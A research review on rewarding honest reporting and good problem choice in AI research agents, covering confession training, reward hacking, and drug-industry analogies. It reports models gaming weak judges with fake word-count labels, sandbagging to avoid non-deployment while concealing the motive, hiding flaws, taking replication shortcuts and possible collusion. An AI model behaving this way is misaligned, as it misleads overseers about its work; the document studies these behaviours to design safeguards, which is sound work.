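Of the methods tested so far, the most similar to the reporting reward is a training method called confessions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output after its answer. When prompted, the model lists the instructions and constraints, including implicit ones, that its answer should have satisfied. It then assesses whether it satisfied each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

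During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score trains only the confession and has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward its answer received and can get more by admitting what it did.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as hacking a test or inventing facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, not 4.4% of violations. If it had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine.

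In a further experiment, GPT-5 Thinking had to write text with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. A weaker model, which was easy to fool because it was bad at counting, judged both the answers and the confessions. GPT-5 Thinking learnt to print "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting incorrect answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end GPT-5 Thinking admitted almost every failure.

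*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same judge could have such different effects. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose it could also trick the judge of its confession half the time. Once the model has cheated, it can easily show how. If the judge accepts this honest confession more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than trying to trick the judge.

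The same condition applies to the reporting reward, which favors honesty if the checker accepts accurate reports more often than false ones. In the worked example, the checker accepted every accurate report and 80% of the false ones. If it had wrongly rejected a quarter of the accurate reports of null results, lying about those results would have earned a higher reward on average. Developers therefore need to measure how often the checker rejects accurate reports of null results as well as how often it accepts false reports.

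Most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues found another weakness when they tested a newer version of the training. In this test, the model believed that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it wanted to stay below the limit. A research agent could similarly list all its runs but leave out why it stopped when it did. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and still not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

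It's also unclear how much of the improvement was greater honesty. Before this training, GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well, and its incorrect confessions included no deliberate omissions. The training may mainly have made its confessions more thorough. The word-counting experiment didn't include a model that learnt the same task without confession training, so nobody knows how honest the confessions would have been without it.

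An independent replication with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, produced a similar but limited result. The model had to write five sentences of set lengths and label each with its word count, and a weak judge trusted the labels. A program determined the reward for the confession by counting the words, which is a more reliable check than OpenAI used. Over 100 training steps, the confessions became more honest, although exact compliance with the task stayed at or below 10%. They remained honest when instructions pressured the model to appear successful, but almost never when instructions ordered it to claim full compliance. Most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the model had to count every word before confessing, which suggests that it had usually failed to check its work rather than lied.

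The replication did not fully reproduce OpenAI's experiment because Qwen3-8B did not discover the trick by itself, and its instructions had to ask for the labels. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the same difficulty. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained with many forms of reinforcement learning, but they learnt to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. Independent groups may therefore need larger models to test whether confessions work on hacks that a model has learnt from its reward.

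OpenAI's results suggest that a model can earn a separate reward for admitting failure while another reward still encourages cheating. They don't show that a research agent would report honestly on days of experiments. The tests concerned whether a model had followed its instructions in one answer, and none included a selection reward or required the model to account for hundreds of discarded runs. The confession also leaves the main answer unchanged, so an agent could publish an exaggerated paper and admit the exaggeration in a separate file. A developer would have to give readers the confession too, or apply the reporting reward to the paper itself.

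The developer must also keep a study in the random draw for re-runs after the agent admits a flaw in it. Suppose the developer instead cancelled any re-run. For the hypothesis with a 30% chance, the agent would lose an average of 0.30 in selection reward by admitting the flaw but only 0.2 in reporting reward by hiding it, so it would learn to hide flaws. The developer can still warn readers about the flaw or ignore the study's conclusion.

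### One model or several

A developer could train one model with both rewards by applying the selection reward only to the choice of hypothesis and the reporting reward only to the report. OpenAI separated the rewards for answers and confessions in a similar way. The agent would then not be rewarded for choosing simple hypotheses just because they are easy to report accurately. Luck in the re-runs would also add no noise to the training of the report.

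However, the same parameters produce both parts, so a habit learnt in one may appear in the other. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that a habit of honest reporting learnt on short questions carried over to very different tasks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school question, correctly half of the time, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave it much longer tasks with a hidden objective that it was told to keep secret, such as booking flights while secretly choosing only one expensive airline. When asked, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained model almost always admitted it. Further questions to the trained model recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

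Training the model to be honest about small factual mistakes had therefore made it more honest in a very different situation. But its behaviour did not improve, since Li and colleagues found no significant change in how often it completed its hidden objective. The training may also need examples that the model would otherwise have lied about. When the exchanges included only the truthful admissions and did not train the model to give wrong answers first, they reportedly had almost no effect elsewhere. A reporting reward may likewise teach little if the agent trains mostly on successful experiments, because these give it nothing to hide.

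Dishonesty can spread in the same way. Researchers at Anthropic tried to train models to always tell the truth in a specially marked section of their output, even if they lied elsewhere. The models told the same lies inside the section. No version of this training worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the section. OpenAI's word-counting experiment is more hopeful, since the model learnt to admit in its confessions that it was cheating, even while it learnt to cheat in its answers. The results are hard to reconcile, but one difference is that the Anthropic researchers had often trained their models to lie, while OpenAI's model had only learnt to exploit a poor judge.

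The alternative is to use one model to choose hypotheses and another to write the reports. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should similarly give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest. The employer can then offer strong incentives for the measurable tasks without drawing effort away from the rest. Their proof assumes that workers dislike uncertain pay, which doesn't apply to agents, but strong incentives for one task can also draw an agent's effort away from others. A reporting model that never receives a selection reward has no incentive to make the results look better.

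A drawback of using separate models is that the reporter has access only to the record. Barak and colleagues point out that a model confessing to its own behaviour can draw on the internal activity that produced it, including reasoning it never wrote down. They haven't yet tested how much this helps. A separate reporter might describe every run accurately but miss that the other model chose a data set because it expected a flattering result.

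The models could also collude against the developer. Tomašev and colleagues define collusion as agents secretly working together for their own gain at the expense of other agents or the rules. A reporter whose reward doesn't depend on the success of the hypotheses has little to gain from colluding. But even without an incentive to collude, a reporter that began as a copy of the proposer could share its habits and overlook the same mistakes.

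A developer could compare a single model that does both tasks with an arrangement in which a separate model writes the reports, giving both the same hypotheses, records and re-runs. If the single model's reports became less accurate as the selection reward increased and the separate reporter's did not, the single model would be carrying habits from one task to the other or shifting effort between them, and the extra model would be worth its cost. If both were equally accurate, the developer could keep the single model, which knows more about its own work.

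## Where a reward for choosing problems can come from

The selection reward in the previous section gave the agent a fixed amount when a hypothesis passed an independent re-run. A developer could also base the reward on a model's prediction of how other researchers will receive the work, or on how far the result changes an observer's beliefs. A fourth option is to penalise the agent for each test and reward it if the hypothesis passes. An agent could learn something about choosing problems from any of the four, but it could also learn to exploit them, and most of them favour safe ideas.

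### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes reinforcement learning from community feedback, with citations as the feedback. The researchers paired papers from the same subfield and period and treated the one with more citations as the better idea. They kept only pairs that differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. A model called Scientific Judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks a paper. Its reward is 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it picks the other.

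In the August 2026 version of the paper, the most accurate judge, a 30-billion-parameter model, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs. An answer counted only if the judge chose correctly with the papers in both orders. The same model had scored 69.7% before this training, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without it. The trained judge did about as well (83.1%) on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training pairs.

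Grant panels managed only about 53% among the best-scoring grants, but they had a much harder task. They judged proposals, while the model read abstracts of finished papers. The model's main test also left out close cases, because one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

The researchers then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin tournament, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

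*r* = wins / (G − 1),

where G is the number of ideas. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 0.71. The average reward is always 0.5, so it can't reveal whether the whole batch is good or bad.

Three other language models compared the larger generator's ideas with those of its untrained version, and a majority picked the trained generator's idea in 81.5% of cases. Citations explain only part of this improvement, because the generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons when the researchers used a judge without citation training. Measured from an even 50%, 23 of the 31.5 points gained did not depend on the citation data. The paper acknowledges that nobody carried out any of the ideas. In the work of Si and colleagues, an AI agent's ideas lost their lead once researchers had done the experiments.

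Scientific Judge is also not blind to results. Most abstracts report results, and papers with more positive findings tend to attract more citations, so the judge can learn to favor impressive results. The generator writes its ideas as titles and abstracts, so it may get a higher reward by writing as though the study had already succeeded. A developer could measure how much the judge relies on results by deleting them from the test abstracts and checking how much its accuracy falls.

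A deeper problem is that citations measure how a community receives a paper as well as what the paper is worth. Researchers may cite a paper because it is useful, because its topic is fashionable or because they want to criticise it. The judge has learnt more than which people and subjects are popular, since training improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points even on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about similar topics. It also predicted which papers received better conference reviews (88.5%) and more online attention (86.3%). Those predictions are useful, but reviews and attention also measure reception, and a valuable paper that the whole field overlooks would do badly on all three measures.

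The agent gets this reward immediately, but the judge behind it was trained on papers up to 2024 and has learnt what researchers valued then. It has also learnt mostly from early citations. The 2025 papers in the test had only about 7 to 19 months to collect citations, so a paper that became influential later would count as a failure. The researchers suggest addressing this by modelling how citations grow over time.

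Comparing papers in pairs also favours safe ideas. Suppose one idea always brings 20 citations, while another brings 1,000 one time in ten and 5 otherwise. The bold idea brings 104.5 citations on average, about five times as many as the safe one. But the safe idea wins 90% of the comparisons, so a judge rewarded for predicting the winner should choose it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* defines impact as the expected number of citations, which would favour the bold idea, but its training labels record only which paper in each pair had more. A judge that predicted the number of citations would avoid this bias, although it would need many examples to learn how often bold ideas succeed.

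### Learning from hindsight

A judge can learn from research results even if it doesn't see them when scoring a proposal. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach mainly to quantum research. A student model scores each proposal on six qualities, including novelty, importance and generality, using only information from the time of the proposal. A teacher model with access to later evidence then diagnoses the student's worst errors and revises the student's scoring guide. For example, if the student gave high novelty scores to proposals that merely claimed to be new, the teacher can revise the guide to require better evidence. A screening step rejects revisions that give away later outcomes, and the system keeps a revision only if it also improves the student's scoring of other proposals.

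The model's parameters never change, so everything the student learns is in its written guide, rules and notes. A developer can read these and look for bias. This is an advantage over the judges that Mule and colleagues trained, whose explanations shrank to a few uninformative words.

Hindsight has its own bias, because the scores treated as correct come from another model that has seen the later evidence. That model may overrate a proposal that was merely lucky, as people did in Baron and Hershey's experiments. The student may also remember from its original training how some of the research turned out, and Fan and colleagues do not rule this out.

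The study's second aim was to learn what individual researchers prefer. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and some made opposite choices on the same pair. The system starts with the community's average preferences and adjusts them to fit each person's choices. In a separate user test, people engaged more with the proposals that their personalised rankings put first. This suggests the system learnt what interested them, but a researcher can be interested in a proposal that later fails.

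In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further and used individual taste as a training reward. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas written for 400 real research requests. Gu, Lin and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings, then used each reward model to train a small model to propose ideas. The two people's reward models were fairly interchangeable. The first person's model correctly ordered 75% of the second person's pairs of ideas, compared with 80% for the second person's own model. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings correctly ordered only 46% to 62% of those pairs. The test included only two people, but it suggests that a developer can't safely replace researchers' ratings with a model's.

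Gu and colleagues also tried to prevent the idea generator from gaming the reward. Before scoring an idea, their system rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. A separate judge deducts points if the idea repackages existing work or presents an expected outcome as an established result. A generator trained with the judge from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* could benefit from the same precautions.

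One of the two people preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Chance could easily produce either result. Even a clear win would have shown only that the researchers liked the ideas, since the reward came from ratings, not experiments.

### How far a result changes an opinion

Belief shift rewards a study for how much it changes an observer's beliefs. Gross and Bergstrom used the idea to model how scientists value experiments, and *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a computable score. The system receives a data set but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs a program to test it, and uses the result to choose what to propose next.

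To measure the belief shift, the system asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. Suppose it asks *n* times in each round and gets *k* yes answers before the result and *k*′ after it. Two beta distributions, which are curves showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is, represent the model's belief:

before: Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

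after: Beta(1 + *k* + *k*′, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *k*′).

The size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D = ∫ P(θ | result) × log [P(θ | result) / P(θ)] dθ,

where θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis, P(θ) is the curve before the result and P(θ | result) is the curve after it. Agarwal and colleagues count a result as surprising only if the average belief also crosses 0.5, so that the model changes its mind about whether the hypothesis is more likely true or false.

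GPT-4o was asked 30 times before seeing the result and 30 times after. If it answers yes 24 times before and never after, its average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.40. If it answers yes 16 times before and 13 times after, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.48. Both shifts count as surprises, and the search gives each one a reward of 1 regardless of its size.

The second case could be noise. If the model's answers were coin tosses and it answered yes 16 times in the first round, an uninformative result would still count as a surprise 43% of the time. Models often answer more consistently than that, so these false surprises may be rare. A developer could reduce the problem by rewarding the size of the shift or requiring a larger one.

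Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 data sets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. The system searches a tree in which every hypothesis builds on earlier ones. It favours branches that have already produced many surprises but also returns to branches it has rarely tried. On average, it found 5–29% more surprising hypotheses than other search methods with the same budget, and it did best on 17 of the 21. The researchers used the reward only to guide the search, not to train the model, so the study can't show whether an agent would learn to ask better questions on new data.

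Hypotheses that shifted the model's beliefs fairly often surprised people too. Three raters, recruited online and holding a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, assessed each hypothesis. Of the hypotheses the system found by belief shift, 67% surprised the raters (confidence interval 63–71%). When the system instead searched for hypotheses that the model directly rated as surprising, interesting or useful, only 11–21% surprised them. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but some were unfamiliar with the subject of the data. Agreement with the model was about the same among raters with low and high familiarity.

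Raters found the hypotheses chosen by belief shift no more useful than the others. They gave them an average usefulness score of 0.79 out of 1, while the other three methods scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Scores for interest were also similar. A large belief shift may therefore mark a result as unexpected even when people don't need to know it. An agent trained on belief shift could still be rewarded for trivial questions, like the earlier one about counting files.

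The observer must also be well informed. If a test is perfectly accurate and the observer's probabilities are right, a hypothesis with probability *p* changes the observer's mind with probability *p* when *p* is below 50%, and 1 − *p* when it is above. A claim to which the observer gives 90% will then surprise it only 10% of the time. But if a poorly informed observer gives 90% to claims that are true only 40% of the time, 60% of them will surprise it. An agent could keep earning rewards by finding the observer's mistakes, even if textbooks already contain the correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprising a model is only a proxy for novelty to people, and suggest including the research literature when calculating surprise.

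If the agent reports its own beliefs, it can also pretend to expect the opposite of what it really expects. An observer that the agent doesn't control would prevent this, although the agent could still fabricate a surprising result if nobody checked it.

Belief shift rewards evenly balanced questions the most, as the ranking by expected information did, whereas the other three sources favour safe hypotheses. A safe claim rarely changes anyone's mind, and a disproved assumption earns as much as a confirmed one. In most of the surprises the system found, the model went from believing a hypothesis to doubting it. Long shots also earn little, because under the rule about crossing 0.5, a well-informed observer would change its mind about hypothesis C, the long shot in the earlier example, only 3% of the time.

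### What a re-run measures

An independent re-run checks whether a finding is real, which neither citations nor belief shift can do reliably. The reward arrives as soon as the second experiment finishes, which may take minutes or hours for computer experiments. Re-running one study in five adds roughly a fifth to the cost of these experiments. In medicine, a re-run could add years and millions of dollars.

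AI agents could do much of this work if they were good at replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces 310 tasks based on 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent reads a paper with one figure removed and tries to reproduce that figure within an hour, using a seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip. If the original experiment was too big, the agent should run a smaller version that tests the same claim.

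The limits keep the tasks affordable, but a smaller experiment may give a different answer. For eight other figures, the researchers allowed full-size replications of up to eight hours on eight chips, up to about 450 times the chip time of the limited tasks. A developer who re-runs only small versions will save money but may reward hypotheses that hold only at a small scale.

Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of the tasks. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent based on a much larger model. An automated judge scores each attempt using criteria written for that task and hidden from Faraday. The judge has ten minutes to read the code, rerun it if necessary and compare the new figure with the original. The reward is the average of three such scores. By this measure, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73%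 of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 test tasks.

The judge was more consistent than accurate. The researchers asked experts to rank the same attempts and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
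| The judge with an expert | 0.19 | 60% |

Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their judge disagreed with a simpler one, so these figures probably understate normal agreement. Averaging three assessments makes the reward steadier, but it can't correct a preference that all three share.

Experts also preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' work in 29 of 41 cases. The researchers had selected cases in which the automated judge strongly favoured Faraday, so the experts often disagreed with the judge even when its preference was strong.

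Other agents' attempts show why a developer has to check the re-run as well as the original study. In one task, the original experiment tested whether skills that a game-playing agent had learnt would help with new tasks. Claude's best attempt gave the agent a library that already included the skills it needed. A developer who looked only at the figure could conclude that the claim had passed, although the re-run never tested it.

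Faraday avoided this shortcut, but its own reward would make it a questionable choice for testing another agent's hypotheses. Part of its score depends on how closely its figure resembles the original, and another part on how well the replication supports the paper's claim. This scoring makes sense when the original finding is probably true. If the re-run decided another agent's selection reward, the same scoring would encourage Faraday to confirm false hypotheses. The agent doing the re-run needs its own result-blind reward, based on whether it ran the right experiment and reported it accurately.

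A failed re-run is also weak evidence that a hypothesis is false. Faraday could not reproduce several results that Falck and colleagues believed were sound. Such failures make it harder for a research agent to learn, because it needs more tests. In the earlier example with data and architecture hypotheses, telling the two kinds apart took about 370 tests of each when a test detected 80% of true effects. It takes about 860 of each if re-runs detect only 50%, with the same false-positive rate.

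A fixed reward for passing a re-run favours safe ideas more than any other source of reward does. Hypothesis A, which everybody already believed, would earn it almost every time. A developer can correct this by multiplying the reward by the value of the finding, but then somebody has to estimate that value.

### Making the agent pay for a test

If the developer pays for every re-run, an agent loses nothing by proposing a hypothesis that it expects to fail. With a stake, the agent gives up some of its reward to have a hypothesis tested and receives a larger reward if the hypothesis passes.

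*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies this arrangement using the example of a drug company and a regulator. The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator doesn't. A trial costs the company $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones.

If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to earn 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −$5 million from a trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to earn 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = $40 million, so it runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. The regulator can deter the company by approving only 0.5% of ineffective drugs, which brings the expected profit back to −$5 million.

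The general condition is that nobody should expect to profit from testing a false hypothesis. If C is the stake and *f*(Z) is the payment after a result Z, then for every false hypothesis

E[*f*(Z)] ≤ C.

For a fixed prize S and a false-positive rate α, this becomes α × S ≤ C. With a stake of 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the prize can be at most 20. The developer does not need to know how many of the agent's hypotheses are true, which helps when training a new agent. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces the approach to earlier work by Tetenov, who linked the threshold for approval to the cost of an experiment and the benefit of passing.

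The prize can also depend on how strong the evidence is. Bates and colleagues show that a payment satisfies the condition exactly when it equals the stake multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when the hypothesis is false. In the drug trial, approval is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely for an effective drug as for an ineffective one, while rejection is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 times as likely. A contract could therefore pay 16 times the stake after approval and 0.21 times after rejection. A company with an ineffective drug would get back, on average, 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1 times its stake, so it would expect no profit.

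According to the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), paying in inverse proportion to the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, would give false hypotheses an infinite expected profit. When a hypothesis is false, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rare tiny values would bring payments so large that the average is infinite.

A research agent, unlike the company, usually doesn't know whether its hypothesis is true. If it gives the hypothesis a probability *p* and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, its expected profit is

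S × [0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)] − C.

With a stake of 1 and a prize of 10, the test is profitable when *p* is above 6.7%. The three hypotheses from the earlier example would then look like this:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Profit with a prize of 10 | Prize based on value | Profit with that prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 6.85 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0.50 | 3.25 | 4 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.03 | −0.28 | 100, with a stricter test | 1.89 |

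A fixed prize encourages the agent to test A and give up on C, although C is the best choice and A the worst. A prize based on the value of a positive result ranks the choices correctly. Confirming A is worth nothing because everyone already acts on it.

C needs a stricter test because a prize of 100 would break the condition at a false-positive rate of 5%. An agent could expect to gain 4 by testing a hypothesis it knew to be false. The table assumes a rate of 0.5%, at which the agent would expect to lose 0.5. Keeping the power at 80% would take roughly 70–90% more data, and if the stake rose in proportion, C's expected profit would fall to about 1.1. A developer can therefore offer large prizes for unlikely discoveries without encouraging false claims, but it has to pay for better evidence and again needs an advance judge to estimate what each discovery would be worth.

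The calculation also depends on the test's actual false-positive rate. If the agent designs the test and 20% of false hypotheses pass it, even a prize of 10 gives the agent an expected profit of 1 on a hypothesis to which it assigns zero probability. The developer should therefore design the test or check it independently.

Risk-averse people may refuse a stake even when their hypothesis is good, though Bates and colleagues prove that, under their condition, risk aversion never makes a false hypothesis attractive. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models this decision as opting in or out of the test. An agent trained on its average reward is not risk-averse, but training can create a similar problem. If most of a new agent's hypotheses have a 3% chance of being true and the prize is 10, the agent loses an average of 0.28 on each of those tests. It will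 learn to propose nothing, and will then receive no more results to learn from.

A developer could subsidise tests early in training. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a related model in which the agent is unsure whether its product works and learns as results arrive, while the regulator pays part of the cost. Alternatively, the developer could give the agent a fixed number of tests that it must use. The agent would then have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, because testing one would mean giving up the chance to test another.

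A developer could also reward agents for accurately forecasting their own results. The reward could follow what *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* calls a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast receives the highest reward on average.

### The four sources compared

| Source | What it measures | When the reward arrives | How an agent could game it | Does it favour safe ideas? |
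|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on past results | How researchers will probably receive the work | At once, but based on what researchers valued in earlier years | Persuasive wording, or claims of results it doesn't have | Yes, if the judge learns only which of two ideas did better |
| Belief shift | How far a result changes an observer's opinion | After the experiment | Trivial questions, gaps in the observer's knowledge, or invented surprises | No, but it favours evenly balanced questions over long shots |
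| Independent re-run | Whether the finding holds up | After a second experiment | Obvious claims, or tests that false hypotheses easily pass | Yes, strongly, unless the reward grows with the finding's value |
| Stake | Whether the agent was right to risk some of its reward | After the test | Obvious claims, or a test with a high false-positive rate | Yes with a fixed prize, less so if the prize reflects the finding's value |

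## Human institutions that reward honest results and good choices separately

Drug companies face something like separate rewards for honest reporting and for good choices. Trial rules limit what a company can claim. For example, investigators in the later heart trials had to register their main outcome in advance. A company's profit depends on choosing drugs that work, because regulators should reject the others. But unlike a single research agent, a company consists of many people, and its managers can reward them for something other than finding drugs that work.

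The company's own incentive to choose well may also be weaker than it looks. An article in Fortune (2019) compares the drug industry to a waiter who drops four plates out of five and adds their cost to the bill for the one that arrives. If buyers of successful drugs pay for the failures, the company loses less by choosing badly. A research agent similarly has less reason to choose well unless it must stake some of its reward on each test.

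### Truth-seeking and progression-seeking

*Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses what prevents companies from adopting "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to end a project earlier. In The Medicine Maker's interview *Accepting R&D Failure*, Lendrem describes the underlying conflict between truth-seeking and progression-seeking. A truth-seeking team runs the experiment that will best show whether a drug is any good, even if the result could end the project, while a progression-seeking team tries to get the drug to the next stage.

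Lendrem's example is a 1990 meeting about whether to apply for permission to test a drug in people. The data did not look great, and the company had a quota for applications that year. Lendrem wanted either to drop the drug or to run another toxicity study. The argument against the study was that it would delay the application and might produce more bad news.

Nobody in this story had to falsify anything. The team would have earned the full reporting reward, because the awkward experiment would never have entered the record.

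Lendrem also blames the industry's efforts to speed up development. Companies began to run tasks in parallel, and by 2010 they had halved the development time of successful drugs. But most drugs fail, and companies were now spending more on each drug before it failed. Suppose a drug has to pass two tests that cost 1 unit each, and 80% of drugs fail the first. Running the tests in sequence costs an average of 1.2 units per drug, while running them together costs 2.

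Quotas aren't the only reason researchers persist with failing ideas. *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug*, a review of sorafenib trials, found that researchers were good at confirming where the drug helped but slow to abandon uses that did badly in testing. They kept trying it without success against lung cancer, breast cancer and glioma, a type of brain tumour. The review suggests that demand from doctors and patients may be one reason.

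### AstraZeneca's five criteria

AstraZeneca is the best-known company to have tried to move from progression-seeking to truth-seeking. Its teams had worked towards goals for the number of projects. *In Vitro Cancer Models* reports that these goals seemed to lead to worse decisions than an emphasis on understanding the biology. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), AstraZeneca brought more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average in 2005–2010, but a higher proportion of them failed. Rewarding teams for moving projects forward would be expected to produce this pattern.

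In 2011 the company adopted the "5R" framework, a set of criteria for choosing projects. *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma* explains most of what they require:

- The right target: strong evidence links the disease to the protein on which the drug acts.
- The right tissue: enough of the drug reaches the part of the body that needs it.
- The right safety: the drug has a clear safety margin, and the team understands risks such as damage to genes.
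- The right patients: the team has identified the people whom the drug is most likely to help.
- The right commercial potential: the drug would have a worthwhile market.

A sixth factor, the right culture, was meant to encourage truth-seeking. The reform therefore improved advance judgement and changed what the company expected of its staff.

PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* reports that the share of molecules that got from preclinical work to the end of Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The industry average was about 6%.

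AstraZeneca evaluated itself, and its employees and shareholders reported the figures. The company also changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence*, which discusses the figures in a debate about animal testing, lists changes to target validation, the modelling of drug doses, biomarkers (measurable signs of a drug's effect), patient selection and safety assessment. It concludes that the rise can't show what any change to animal testing contributed. For the same reason, the rise can't show what the change in culture contributed.

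Drug development was also improving elsewhere. *The endless frontier* found that early-stage failure rates had fallen in most areas of medicine, and significantly in cancer research. AstraZeneca develops many cancer drugs, so it may have benefited from the same trend. BioCentury adds that the company's data covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and considers novel biology a more informative test.

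Another problem is that the 19% must depend partly on drugs the company chose under the old system. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, so few candidates chosen after 2011 could have finished Phase III by 2016. The reform could have affected which of the older drugs the company continued, but not which ones it originally chose.

A success rate is also an incomplete measure of good choices. A company that starts 100 drugs with a 4% success rate gets 4 successes, while one that starts 20 with a 19% rate gets 3.8. The second company spends much less but doesn't produce more medicines. It may also learn less. *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* argues that the most valuable product of drug development is information about diseases and how drugs work, and that failed projects supply some of it.

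According to *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products*, AstraZeneca warned against relying too heavily on one of its own criteria, commercial forecasts, because they may be wrong by the time a drug is on sale. A judge who estimates a research question's importance in advance has the same difficulty.

### Chorus, a unit that did not need its drugs to succeed

Eli Lilly, another large drug company, separated truth-seeking from the rest of development in 2001 by creating a small autonomous unit called Chorus. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) explains that Chorus takes a drug from candidate selection to clinical proof of concept, or early evidence in people that the drug is likely to work. Other teams then handle late-stage development.

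Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) describes how Chorus worked. Its staff identified the facts that most affected a drug's chance of reaching the market, such as whether it acted on its target, and designed small trials to establish them. They valued an experiment by how much it changed that chance, in either direction. The unit expected failures and periodically rewarded them. Staff could not follow a drug into the later stages, so recommending it would not secure them a future job. Chorus had 24 employees and spent 80% of its budget on outside experts and suppliers, partly to get opinions from people with no attachment to the drug.

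This is close to a reward for belief shift. The main weakness of such rewards is that people can earn them by choosing trivial questions, but Chorus's staff couldn't do this because Lilly supplied the drugs and every question was about whether a drug would reach the market.

Two of its cases show why a unit like this should not stop as many projects as possible. Lilly started work on a treatment for psychosis in 2001. Three years later, brain imaging showed that little of the drug reached the central nervous system, but the team argued that tiny amounts would be enough. Chorus took over in 2006 and showed within seven months that the drug had no therapeutic benefit. Lilly had also abandoned a drug for neurological disorders because similar molecules affected vision. Chorus ran several small trials, found no visual problems and revived it. By 2008 the drug was in late Phase II, the middle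 stage of human trials.

By the end of 2007, Chorus had finished work on seven drugs, recommending four for full development and advising Lilly to stop the other three. According to Harvard Business Review, it worked almost twice as fast as the standard process at less than a third of the cost. Later figures from Lilly, reported by Pharmafile, were more modest. By then Chorus had delivered data on 17 molecules, six with positive results, and had reached decisions about 12 months earlier at about half the usual cost. Owens and colleagues also report substantial savings in time and cost over the unit's first decade.

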